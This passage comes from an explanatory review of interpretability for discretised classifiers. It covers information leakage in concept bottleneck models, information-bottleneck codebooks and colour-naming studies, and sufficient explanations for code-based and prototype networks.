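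With these penalties, Cho and colleagues report no dense features. But they count a binary feature as strongly active only when it departs from its usual state, so their method may miss some features that are nearly always on. In layer 11 of a Llama model with a billion parameters, they counted 5,464 active features, against 3,417 for a sparse autoencoder that keeps the k largest strengths. Their features had a lower average interpretability score, again assigned by a language model (0.36 against 0.44). They attribute the lower score to complex features that are hard to put into words, which is roughly what we would expect if the displacement argument is right.

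Cho and colleagues also think that some of the information is spread across features, because binary features split a continuous attribute, such as a colour value, into several parts. When they let groups of four binary features jointly encode one number, the reconstruction error fell by two-fifths and the number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841. If they are right, some of the original 5,464 features were levels of one attribute, and a reader would have had to recombine them.

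### How soft concepts leak

A similar dispute about concept bottleneck models began several years earlier. The concepts in these models have names, so displaced information takes the form of leakage, where a concept's value gives the class predictor information that the concept's name doesn't describe.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They removed all images of 4s and 5s, kept equal numbers of odd and even digits, and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image. A second network then predicted whether each digit was odd or even from the first network's two predicted probabilities. The correct concept values are useless for this task, so the second network should have been right 50 per cent of the time, but it was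 right 69 per cent of the time.

This happens because the probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary the network has learned around the concept. A 9 might get a probability of 0.02 of being a 4, and a 0 might get 0.001. Both mean "no" to a reader, but the second network can use the difference to tell the digits apart. In the experiment, the values for "is a 4" largely followed the direction along which the images varied most (correlation −0.72), and position along that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

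Mahinpei and colleagues finished training the concept network before training the second one, so the concept network was not rewarded for helping to distinguish odd from even numbers. The extra information was a by-product of using probabilities. Training both parts together rewards the concept network for adding more. In another experiment, the class depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts was right 75 per cent of the time. The jointly trained concept model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, and its two concept values evidently contained information about the third number, which could be partly predicted from either of them.

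### Whether hard concepts can leak

Rounding each probability to yes or no removes the difference between 0.02 and 0.001. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the digit test and got 67.3 per cent with soft concepts and 50.5 per cent with hard ones. They concluded that leakage comes only from soft concepts.

Mahinpei and colleagues had already argued that hard concepts can leak too. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and invented concepts with no meaning. Each one recorded on which side of a randomly placed plane an image's pixel values fell. They then predicted odd or even from these concepts, averaging over ten runs:

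| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that worked directly from the pixels reached 99 per cent accuracy. One hard concept can only divide the images into two groups, but ten can produce up to 1,024 combinations of answers, and each combination narrows down what the image looks like. The class predictor can use the combination to roughly identify the image even if no single answer means anything. Hard concepts limit this but don't prevent it. Their accuracy levels off at 78 per cent, while that of soft concepts keeps rising.

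The two experiments are compatible. In the digit test, both hard concepts were "no" for every image, so the class predictor always received the same input. The random concepts differed from image to image. Hard concepts therefore block information within a single answer but not information in a combination of answers. A codebook with many active codes also has most of its capacity in combinations.

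*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a related theoretical result for concept scores computed from image representations. If the representations have d dimensions and straight boundaries can separate the classes, a number of random concepts proportional to d is enough to keep the classes separable with high probability. Splitting the decision into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts, raises the number needed. A long list of arbitrary concepts can thus support accurate predictions, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the named concepts are the right ones.

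Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, side with Mahinpei and colleagues and propose testing a model by removing its most important concepts one at a time and measuring its accuracy. If the model relies on the meaning of its concepts, accuracy should fall quickly, whereas a model that uses them only as a code that identifies the class can still classify accurately using those that remain. A comparison model with random "concepts" still classified about 90 per cent of flower photographs correctly after losing the most important tenth of them. The test's weakness is that accuracy would also fall slowly if several well-defined concepts overlapped, as "black" and "dark" do.

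### A dispute partly about definitions

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, hold that hard models by definition cannot leak. They use "hard model" to mean one that passes on only yes-or-no answers and whose class predictor was trained on the true concept values instead of the predicted ones. The second condition matters because mistakes can also carry information. If a fruit classifier wrongly answers "red" for peaches but never for oranges, a class predictor trained on the predicted answers could learn to use that mistake to recognise peaches. A class predictor trained on the true answers can't learn this, because the mistake isn't in its training data.

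Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn the comparison of soft and hard concepts into a measure. They define leakage as the information that the soft concepts ĉ give about the class y once the hard concepts c are known:

$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the class, in bits. In Mahinpei and colleagues' digit test, the hard concepts leave odd and even equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. An accuracy of 69 per cent means that at most 0.89 bits of uncertainty remain once the probabilities are known, so the leakage is at least 0.11 bits.

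If a model passes on c itself, ĉ adds nothing, so the two terms are equal and the leakage is zero. This holds for any hard concepts, including the hundred random ones that predicted odd and even with 78 per cent accuracy. Under this definition, those concepts passed on only their own values, which happened to be useful. Mahinpei and colleagues treat the same result as a sign of leakage because the concepts encode more about the images than anyone intended. Both sides accept the 78 per cent figure, so further experiments cannot settle this part of the disagreement.

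The definitions also disagree about whether using uncertainty counts as leakage. Lockhart and colleagues constructed data in which the examples of one class were ambiguous, so nobody could tell whether the concept applied. Hard concepts gave 51.9 per cent accuracy. The researchers then made many hard predictions per example with random parts of the network switched off, and passed on the average. Accuracy rose to 95.2 per cent, while the same method stayed at 50.2 per cent on the digit test. They regard this as a legitimate use of uncertainty, not as leakage. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's formula would count it as leakage, because the averages contain a lot of information about the class that a yes or no leaves out.

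Readers of an explanation would find it useful to know whether the class predictor takes from a concept only what its name conveys. A zero on the formula settles this for each hard concept separately, but it doesn't show that the concepts together make sense as a reason. If an explanation cites forty irrelevant features of a bird that together identify the species, every item may be accurate and the reader may still have no idea why the classifier chose that species.

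### What the leakage scores detect

Parisini and colleagues designed two scores that compare each predicted concept with its true value. Concepts-task leakage measures how much more the prediction reveals about the class:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Interconcept leakage does the same for what one concept reveals about another. On several datasets, both scores were close to zero for hard models. In two models of computer-generated shapes, concept accuracy and class accuracy were both 100 per cent. When the researchers replaced the predicted probabilities with the correct concept values, one model was unaffected and the other lost 67 percentage points of class accuracy. The second model's concept predictions were already correct when rounded, so it must have depended on the exact probabilities. The leakage scores predicted this loss,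 which could not be seen in the ordinary accuracy figures. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

These scores measure only information in the concepts, so they miss information that bypasses the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concepts-task leakage of 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is so low because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. A reader who relied on the score alone would therefore put more trust in ECBM's explanations, even though ECBM uses its concepts less.

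Concept embedding models offer the closest parallel to the binary features that Quirke and colleagues studied. These models show a probability for each concept, but they send the class predictor a vector that can hold much more information. When Parisini and colleagues trained them under increasing pressure to predict the concepts correctly, leakage in the probabilities fell, but the vectors came to contain more information about other concepts. Checking only the probabilities would have suggested that the problem was going away. Parisini and colleagues also report that, in earlier experiments on bird photographs, removing up to nine-tenths of the concepts from such models hardly changed their accuracy, which is difficult to explain if the models relied mainly on the named concepts.

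Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, accepts that information leaks but objects to treating all leakage as harmful. Most sets of concepts are incomplete, and a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the missing information reaches the class predictor another way. He calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly when people correct its concepts, and he proposes to train for this by including cases in which all the concepts have been corrected. He also argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. That seems too strong for hard models. If such a model confuses lizards with mammals because it lacks "scales", its concepts still explain the mistaken prediction, even though they lack the information needed to correct it.

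### Finding and counting the displaced information

People who favour discrete codes can reply that displaced information can at least be found. Ragkousis and Parbhoo built a method for this in concept bottleneck models. They first train a decision tree on the true yes-or-no concepts. Each path through the tree ends in a group of examples that these concepts don't divide further. For each group, they then train a small additional tree that may also use the probabilities of the concepts on that path. They keep the same minimum group size, so that a new split can't arise just because smaller groups are allowed. If the additional tree splits the group, it must have used information that the yes-or-no concepts lacked, and the drop in uncertainty about the class gives the leakage in bits.

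They applied this to handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s, using each digit's length, thickness and width as concepts. Only three of the fifteen paths gained a further split. On one of them, splitting on the probability that the digit was long provided 0.230 bits and raised accuracy from 44.9 to 57.7 per cent. When they trained the concept and class predictors together, the split on the same path provided 0.968 bits and accuracy rose to 80.7 per cent. They could therefore see where leakage occurred and that joint training made it much worse.

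In an experiment on bird photographs, the researchers kept 45 of 112 concepts, which left red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers indistinguishable. The additional tree separated the two species by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70 per cent. A user can accept that rule or stop at the hard answers and treat the two species as a tie. The measured leakage fell as the researchers restored more concepts, which suggests that much of it had been compensating for the missing ones.

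The method can only count information that these small trees use. A more flexible class predictor might extract more from the same probabilities, and Ragkousis and Parbhoo acknowledge that the complete trees become hard to read on large datasets. A user who sees a threshold of 70 per cent also learns where the extra information entered, but not what about the two birds moved the probability.

Dense binary features are easier to find than the weak activations they may have replaced. Counting how often each feature is active over a large sample of text is enough to find them, and they all appear in the list of active codes. The weak activations would be easy to miss in a continuous autoencoder, because people usually look at the strongest examples. But the list of active codes leaves out what the codes failed to reconstruct, and in Quirke and colleagues' experiments the binary versions left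 more of the activations unexplained than the continuous ones did. The language model still uses that remainder when it runs normally, so counting the codes can't account for everything that binarisation displaced.

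## The view that the number of codes should fit the task and the reader

On a third view, the value of discrete codes depends on whether the amount of information they carry, in bits, suits the task and the person reading them. In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) give the example of a birdwatcher who talks about sparrows and goldfinches with other experts, but about a red or a yellow bird with a six-year-old. Both vocabularies are correct, but neither would suit the other listener.

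A codebook can likewise be too coarse or too fine. If it is too coarse, the classifier confuses things it should tell apart, or it learns to encode the missing information in some obscure way, as may have happened with Quirke and colleagues' dense features. If it is too fine, readers have to learn distinctions that don't matter for the task.

### The information bottleneck

This view has a mathematical form, the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes it as compressing one variable into a codebook, roughly a set of categories, while keeping as much information as possible about another variable. Let X be the input, Z the code that represents it, and Y whatever the code is supposed to convey, such as the class. The mutual information of two variables is the number of bits by which knowing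 one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Complexity is I(X;Z), the information that the code carries about the input. Informativeness is I(Y;Z), the information that it carries about Y. The best encoder minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

Here β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of informativeness is worth. It is unrelated to the β in the commitment loss.

Suppose a classifier sees sparrows, goldfinches, trout and salmon equally often, and β is 2. The table compares three codebooks on two tasks, and the lowest value of the objective is the best:

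| Codebook | Complexity | Informativeness, bird or fish | Objective, bird or fish | Informativeness, species | Objective, species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code for everything | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| "Bird" and "fish" | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 | 1 bit | −1 |
| One code per species | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 2 bits | −2 |

Using the code "sparrow" instead of "bird" takes an extra bit, which helps if the task is to name the species but adds nothing if the task is to tell birds from fish. When β is 1 or less, a single code does at least as well as any other codebook, because a code can't carry more information about Y than about the input. As β grows without limit, inputs that differ in what they reveal about Y get different codes.

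On this view, the codebook size K is the wrong number to argue about because it only sets the maximum complexity, which is log₂ K bits with one active code. A network that uses only four codes, each equally often, conveys at most 2 bits, however large K is.

### Evidence from words for colours

The main evidence for this trade-off comes from human vocabularies. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) analysed the names that speakers of English and of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies gave to 330 colour chips. They treated each language as an encoder that compresses perceived colours into words. They calculated its complexity and informativeness, and compared the result with the best that any vocabulary of the same complexity could achieve.

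All the languages came close to the limit. To test whether almost any sensible vocabulary would do so, the researchers made 39 variants of each language by rotating its categories around the range of hues. In 93 per cent of cases, the real language achieved a better trade-off than all of its variants. The calculation also depends on how often people talk about each colour. The researchers estimated this from the same naming data, but the result held for languages left out of the estimate.

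A language can be efficient with either a coarse or a fine colour vocabulary, so there is no single correct number of words. However, β differed little between languages and was only slightly above 1 for all of them, in the range where an extra bit of complexity adds the most informativeness.

A shorter account of the same work, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), compares bits with an older measure of complexity, the number of common colour terms. Languages deviated from the optimum by 0.18 on average when the researchers counted bits, and by 0.70 when they counted terms. This may be partly because the older measure assumes sharp borders between colours, whereas speakers often disagree about colours near a border, and the efficient systems also vary in which word they give those colours.

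The pattern extends beyond colour. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) found that a series of increasingly detailed efficient vocabularies reproduces aspects of the hierarchy in animal names. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), personal pronouns, grammatical markers and the colour terms that language models produce when asked are also near the efficiency limit. But the models' internal vectors discard fine distinctions that people keep, so a model with an efficient vocabulary may not represent things as people do.

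One result suggests that discreteness isn't entirely neutral. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game and found that the networks developed vocabularies about as efficient as human ones. This efficiency depended on the networks having to use discrete symbols, which limited the information they could pass on.

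### What the codes are supposed to convey

The colour studies measure how well a listener can recover what the speaker had in mind, whatever the listener wants to do with it. A classifier's codes usually serve a narrower purpose. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, illustrate the difference with a passenger who has only two words to tell an inattentive driver how the steering wheel is turned. If all that matters is whether the car is going straight, the most useful words are "straight" and "veering". The words that best convey the angle split the circle into halves, such as left and right, but may not tell the driver whether the car is going straight. Both vocabularies have two words, so setting a budget in bits doesn't determine which codes a network should learn.

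In one experiment, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of networks to communicate about photographs that people had also named. For one picture, most people wrote "bird" and some wrote "duck". As the networks' messages became more informative, the pairs did better on kinds of objects they hadn't seen in training. But the messages were most similar to a standard set of English word vectors when they were about as informative as the English names, and became less similar beyond that point. Someone who wanted the networks to handle new objects would therefore choose more informative messages than someone who wanted messages organised like English words.

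### An encoder whose codes merge

Peng and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers. Their encoder doesn't always pick the nearest code. It draws a code at random, with nearer codes more likely:

$$P(e_j \mid z) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - e_j \rVert^2)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(-\lVert z - e_i \rVert^2)}$$

With the codes A = (1, 1), B = (4, 1) and C = (2, 4) from the earlier example, the output (3, 1.5) gets B about 95 per cent of the time and A about 5 per cent. The output (2.4, 1.5) lies near the border between A and B, so it gets A 64 per cent of the time and B 35 per cent. The entropy of the draw is 0.3 bits for the first output and 1.0 bit for the second.

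The training loss penalises this entropy:

$$L = \lambda_U L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_I \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_H H(e \mid z) + L_{\text{codes}}$$

The second term is the error in reconstructing the input x from the code. The last stands for the two familiar terms that pull codes and encoder outputs together. The encoder can lower the entropy by moving its outputs away from the borders between codes. When the weight λ_H is high enough, the encoder can lower the total loss by giving up some borders and sending several kinds of input to the same code.

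Peng and colleagues trained each classifier on a detailed task, with 1,000 or 2,000 codes available, then raised λ_H in small steps until the classifier did no better than chance, saving versions along the way. On FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, the early versions had several codes for some classes, including two for different types of handbag. Later, T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses shared a code, and at the end a single code represented everything.

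The researchers also tried penalising complexity instead of entropy, which seems closer to the information bottleneck but gave worse results. Complexity is the entropy of the codes overall minus the entropy of the draw for a given input. A network can therefore reduce it by using fewer codes or by choosing among them more randomly. In training, they penalised an upper bound on complexity, log₂ K minus the entropy of the draw, which rewarded the randomness that the entropy penalty discourages.

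*Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022) proposed an encoder that draws a point from a normal distribution and then takes the nearest code. When Peng and colleagues penalised this encoder's complexity, it kept using many codes, but each became less specific, until any code could stand for any item. Two codebooks can therefore carry equally few bits while only one has codes that a person could interpret, which is a problem for the simplest form of the third view.

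### Accuracy with few labelled examples

Peng and colleagues tested whether coarser codes help on coarser tasks by freezing each saved encoder and training a new class predictor on its codes, using between 1 and 50 labelled examples per class. They trained five encoders for each setting and ran ten trials with each encoder. They used reconstruction error as an inverse measure of complexity.

On FashionMNIST, the new task was to sort items into tops, shoes and everything else. With one labelled example per class, accuracy rose as the codes merged, peaked at roughly 70 per cent and then fell. The rival discrete encoder peaked at 55 per cent and a continuous encoder at 40 per cent. Accuracy probably rose at first because merging codes made each label apply to more items. Three labelled pictures can cover at most three codes, and the predictor has to infer the classes of the other codes from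 their positions. Once shirts and pullovers share a code, a labelled shirt also provides the label for pullovers.

The codes merge items that look alike, which helps only if the task groups them in the same way. The code that grouped T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts also included dresses, which belonged to "everything else" in this task.

Results on the other two datasets confirm this. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy at separating living from non-living things with one example per class rose to about 70 per cent before falling. The continuous encoder did barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the same photographs had to be sorted into 20 groups, accuracy fell steadily from the start. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, since two of the groups are just different sorts of vehicles and there is no reason to expect an encoder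 to merge its codes along such lines. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species, merging codes helped at first when the task was to distinguish animals, plants and fungi.

The benefit of merging shrank as the number of labels grew. With 50 examples per class, the most detailed encoders were close to the best on the coarse tasks. When the task was to identify all 1,010 species and labels were plentiful, the continuous encoder overtook the discrete ones, which had never learned such detailed representations. Two or four active codes per image, instead of one, improved reconstruction but reduced accuracy when there were few labels. Peng and colleagues suggest that combinations of codes begin to behave like continuous vectors.

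With enough labels, software can also choose the level of detail by testing each encoder on examples held back from training. With two examples per class on FashionMNIST, one of them held back, this method reached 73 per cent, while the best encoder reached more than 80 per cent. With 50 examples per class, the method reached 97 per cent. A person's judgement is therefore most useful when labels are scarce.

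In early tests, predictors trained only on positive examples sometimes recognised negative ones almost perfectly, which their training data could not justify. The effect disappeared when Peng and colleagues rescaled the codes, as they did in all the reported experiments. They couldn't fully explain the effect, however, so some caution is needed.

### Choosing a codebook by eye

Peng and colleagues then asked whether people could find the right level of detail themselves. They recruited 80 adults online and divided them into four groups of 20. Each group saw four saved versions of either the new encoder or the rival one, presented either as pictures of the codes or as a curve of reconstruction error during training. Participants read how a computer program would have to group the ten kinds of clothing, and chose the version they thought best for it. Each participant answered three questions,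 in random order. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Encoder | What participants saw | Tops, shoes, other | All ten classes | Three arbitrary groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Pictures of codes | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| New | Error curve | 10% | 70% | 85% |
| Rival | Pictures of codes | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Rival | Error curve | 10% | 80% | 85% |

The most detailed version was the right answer for the ten classes and for the arbitrary groups, which put pullovers, dresses and sneakers together, so participants could get both right by choosing the lowest error. Only the grouping into tops, shoes and other needed a coarser version. For that grouping, 11 out of 20 people were right with pictures of the new encoder's codes, compared with 2 with the error curve. Pictures of the rival encoder's codes did no better than guessing, which would have been right 25 per cent of the time,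 probably because that encoder had kept many blurry codes instead of merging them.

The comparison with error curves is a weak test, since a curve doesn't show which items the codes keep apart. Participants also didn't have to discover the principle themselves. The instructions for those who saw pictures told them to prefer the version with the fewest codes that could still separate the categories, and explained the right answers to two practice questions about clothing. Even so, 90 per cent of the people who saw the new encoder's codes recognised that the arbitrary grouping needed the detailed version, although it also had three groups, so they weren't just counting.

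The study therefore suggests that people who know what to look for can often judge from pictures whether a codebook is detailed enough for a task. The group had only 20 people, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between a third and three-quarters. Photographs may also be harder to judge than clothing. The new encoder's codes for clothing could be turned back into pictures, but for photographs researchers often show a training image instead. Peng and colleagues point out that a single image can hide that a code covers several concepts.

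The study doesn't show that people understand the classifier's individual decisions. No participant saw it sort an item or read an explanation of its decision. Someone could correctly choose the version with one code for all tops without knowing why the classifier had put a particular handbag among the shoes.

### Where the three views part

The views imply different things about what an explanation can cite. The first two differ on whether a reader can learn what every active code stands for. On the third view, the answer depends on whether the codebook has enough bits for the task.

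They also differ on how explanation length depends on codebook size. A larger codebook can include more specific codes, so an explanation might need fewer of them, although citing each one takes more bits. But if the important information lies in combinations of codes, a larger codebook may not shorten explanations.

Discrete codes can reduce a classifier's accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues recovered most of this loss by activating more codes, but Peng and colleagues found that a more restricted encoder could be more accurate on a coarse task with few labels. The loss may therefore depend as much on the task as on the codes.

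The views differ on whether people understand a classifier better when it uses codes. Exact codes might help readers, hidden information might mislead them, and a large number of codes might be too much work to read. Only experiments in which people use explanations of actual decisions can settle this.

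## What an explanation of a discretised classifier can and cannot cite

A classifier with built-in codes determines the class from the codes alone, so two inputs with the same codes get the same class, and any explanation drawn from the codes fits both equally well. In the earlier example, the encoder outputs (3, 1.5) and (4.5, 0.5) both became code B. If they came from a pale bird and a dark one, no explanation could cite the difference in shade, because the later layers never received it.

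Discretisation also discards differences of degree, unless separate codes record them, and how close an output was to the border between two codes. The output (2.4, 1.5) gets code A although it is almost as close to B, and an explanation would cite A just as it would for an output of exactly (1, 1). The reader can't tell that the case was borderline, or that a slightly different photograph of the same bird might have got code B and perhaps another class.

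Discretising a classifier gives the reader a complete list of possible reasons for its decisions. A classifier with 16 codes and 49 positions has 784 code-and-position pairs, and it must base each decision on some combination of them. An auditor could inspect examples of all 16 codes in an afternoon. This wouldn't rule out every unwanted influence, because a combination of codes can convey information that no single code does, as happened with Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts.

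### Sufficient explanations

A short list of codes can look convincing and still leave the class open. A sufficient explanation is a set of cited codes that fixes the predicted class whatever the uncited codes are. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, set out the standard definition. Let M be the classifier, v the input to be explained, with features v₁ to vₙ, and c its predicted class. A set of features S is sufficient if

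$$\forall x:\ \bigwedge_{j \in S} (x_j = v_j) \rightarrow M(x) = c$$

Every possible input that agrees with v on the features in S also gets class c. The explanation is minimal if dropping any feature from S would break this guarantee.

With codes, there are only finitely many inputs to check. If an explanation cites m of n positions and each position can take K values, there are K^(n − m) ways to fill the others. Continuous features have infinitely many possible values, and hardly any other input will match a value such as 0.52 exactly. Explanations over them therefore have to state ranges or distances, and require a proof that the class stays the same throughout.

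Suppose a bird classifier divides each image into four patches and gives each patch one of four codes. "Cap" scores +3, "wing" +1, "sky" 0 and "foot" −2, and the classifier predicts class A if the total is positive. One image reads cap, wing, sky, sky, so its total is 4. To test a candidate explanation, we keep the cited patches and fill each of the others with the worst code for class A, which is "foot":

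| Cited codes | Total of cited codes | Lowest total of the rest | Worst case | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 3 | −6 | −3 | No |
| Cap, wing | 4 | −4 | 0 | No |
| Wing, both skies | 1 | −2 | −1 | No |
| Cap, both skies | 3 | −2 | 1 | Yes |
| Cap, wing, one sky | 4 | −2 | 2 | Yes |

Cap and wing contribute the entire total of 4, but they aren't sufficient for this decision, because one of the 16 ways to fill the other two patches, foot and foot, brings the total down to 0. Every sufficient explanation must therefore cite sky at least once. Sky scores 0, but it matters because a patch coded as sky can't be coded as foot. Most people wouldn't think of sky as a reason here, and an explanation that listed codes by score would leave it out.

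We can also ask which patches someone would have to change to alter the class. Changing the cap to a foot is enough, and so is changing any two of the other three patches to feet. Canizales and colleagues call these minimal sets contrastive explanations, and they use the known result that a set is sufficient if it includes at least one patch from every contrastive explanation. Here, a sufficient set must include the cap and at least two of the other three patches, so there are exactly three minimal sufficient explanations. Someone who receives only one of them may not realise that the others exist.

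The check was easy because the scores add up. If the later layers combine codes in more complicated ways, software may have to try every combination of codes at the uncited positions. With 512 codes and 20 such positions, there are about 10⁵⁴ combinations, so the check can be impossible in practice even though it is finite.

The strict definition also covers arrangements that no photograph would show. If a bird's feet never took up more than one patch, the worst case for cap and wing would be 2, and the two codes would be sufficient. An explanation can therefore be shorter if we assume that some arrangements never occur.

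Canizales and colleagues shorten explanations in another way. They take an ordinary image classifier and a list of named concepts, and either keep or erase each concept in the classifier's internal representation. An explanation is sufficient if the class stays the same under every combination of erasures among the uncited concepts. In the bird example, if erasing a patch sets its score to 0, cap alone is sufficient, and so is wing alone. Neither explanation needs sky, because erasing a patch can remove evidence for class A but can't introduce a foot.

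The number of combinations still doubles with each uncited concept. Canizales and colleagues show that one run is enough if restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, and they report evidence for this assumption. But a code that counts against the class can violate it. An image with the codes cap, wing, foot and sky has a total of 2. With only the wing kept, the total is 1 and the class is still A, but restoring the foot lowers the total to −1. In practice, as they acknowledge, erasing one concept may also alter the strength of others, so the guarantee depends on how far the erasure leaves other concepts unchanged.

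### Sufficient explanations without codes

Prototype networks show how long sufficient explanations can become when features are continuous. ProtoPNet (2019) learns prototypes, which are vectors taken from parts of training images. It divides a new image into a grid, measures how similar each position is to each prototype, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. It computes each class score as a weighted sum of these similarities. Its explanation shows a fixed number of the most similar prototypes.

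*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example in which an explanation that shows only the most similar prototype is misleading. A network has to distinguish royal from emperor penguins. One image has a similarity of 8 to the prototype for a royal penguin's beak and 3 or less to the other prototypes, and the network classifies it as royal by 115 points to 47. A second image has the same similarity to the royal beak, but 6 to the emperor's beak and 7 to its yellow neck patch, and the network classifies it as an emperor by 137 points to 115. The explanation cites the royal beak for both images, because it is the most similar prototype in each.

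Soria and colleagues' alternative, the abductive latent explanation, cites pairs of an image position and a prototype until the cited distances guarantee the class. A cited distance also limits the distances to all other prototypes. For a position with vector z and prototypes p and q, the triangle inequality gives

$$|d(z,p) - d(p,q)| \le d(z,q) \le d(z,p) + d(p,q)$$

The earlier codes A and B, treated as prototypes, are 3 apart, and the vector (3, 1.5) is 1.12 from B. These two distances imply only that the vector is between 1.88 and 4.12 from A. Its actual distance from A is 2.06.

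The software uses these limits to calculate the highest and lowest possible similarity for each prototype. For each rival class, it then picks the similarities within those limits that most favour the rival. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the explanation is sufficient. The software adds pairs until the explanation passes this test, then removes every pair that isn't needed to pass it. A second method calculates tighter limits by finding the vector where spheres around the cited prototypes intersect, but it exceeded a two-day time limit on some datasets. A third method keeps ProtoPNet's ranking of prototypes and extends the list until it is sufficient.

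Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets. The table gives average explanation lengths, and for every dataset except CIFAR-10 the figures for pairs come from five randomly chosen images per class:

| Dataset | Positions | Pairs, correct predictions | Pairs, incorrect predictions | Ranked prototypes, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16 | 6.2 | – | 8.8 |
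| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 1 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 36.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 classes) | 1 | 276.7 | 394.3 | 867.6 |
| Oxford Flowers | 16 | 394.8 | 973.5 | 193.6 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 49 | 670.9 | 98,000 | 217.0 |
| Oxford Pet | 49 | 748.9 | 18,130 | 67.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 49 | 992.1 | 31,634 | 12.3 |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because citing a ranked prototype limits its similarity at every position at once. Still, most of these explanations are far too long to read. For misclassified birds, the software had to cite every pair. Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation might be a sign that the prediction is unreliable.

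They also conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, since the ten most similar prototypes usually don't guarantee the class. The averages don't quite support "nearly all". Correct predictions for cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so quite a few may have needed ten or fewer. The method can also overstate how many prototypes an explanation needs, because its limits allow for vectors that no image would produce. A shorter explanation might therefore be sufficient but still fail the test.

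Codes would limit the length of these explanations. If a classifier computes the class only from one code at each of 49 positions, citing all 49 fixes the class, whereas citing a vector's distance to one prototype doesn't fix where the vector lies. But Soria and colleagues tested continuous networks, so their results don't show how many of the 49 codes an explanation of a discretised bird classifier would need. In the small example above, the explanation needed three of the four codes.

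### Codes that the classifier does not use

These guarantees fail when researchers fit a codebook to a classifier that is already trained. Suppose the classifier predicts "bird" if the first coordinate of a vector exceeds the second by more than 2, and "fish" otherwise. It classifies (3, 1.5) as a fish and (4.5, 0.5) as a bird. If the codebook assigns both vectors code B, citing B doesn't determine the class, and neither does citing every code in the codebook.

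The simplest measure of this gap is distortion, but the size of an error does not determine whether it changes the class. A more direct test is to pass the code to the later layers in place of the original vector and count how often the class changes. Here B = (4, 1) gives "bird", so the substitution changes one of the two predictions.

Researchers can also remove the cited code's direction from the classifier's activations. If h is the activation vector and v the vector for the code, the result is

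$$h_{\perp} = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Removing B's direction from (3, 1.5) leaves about (−0.18, 0.71). Removing it from A = (1, 1) leaves the same vector, because (3, 1.5) and A differ by (2, 0.5), which is half of B. The operation erases every difference along B's direction, including differences between vectors with different codes. A change in the output therefore shows that something along this direction mattered, but that may include more than the cited code.

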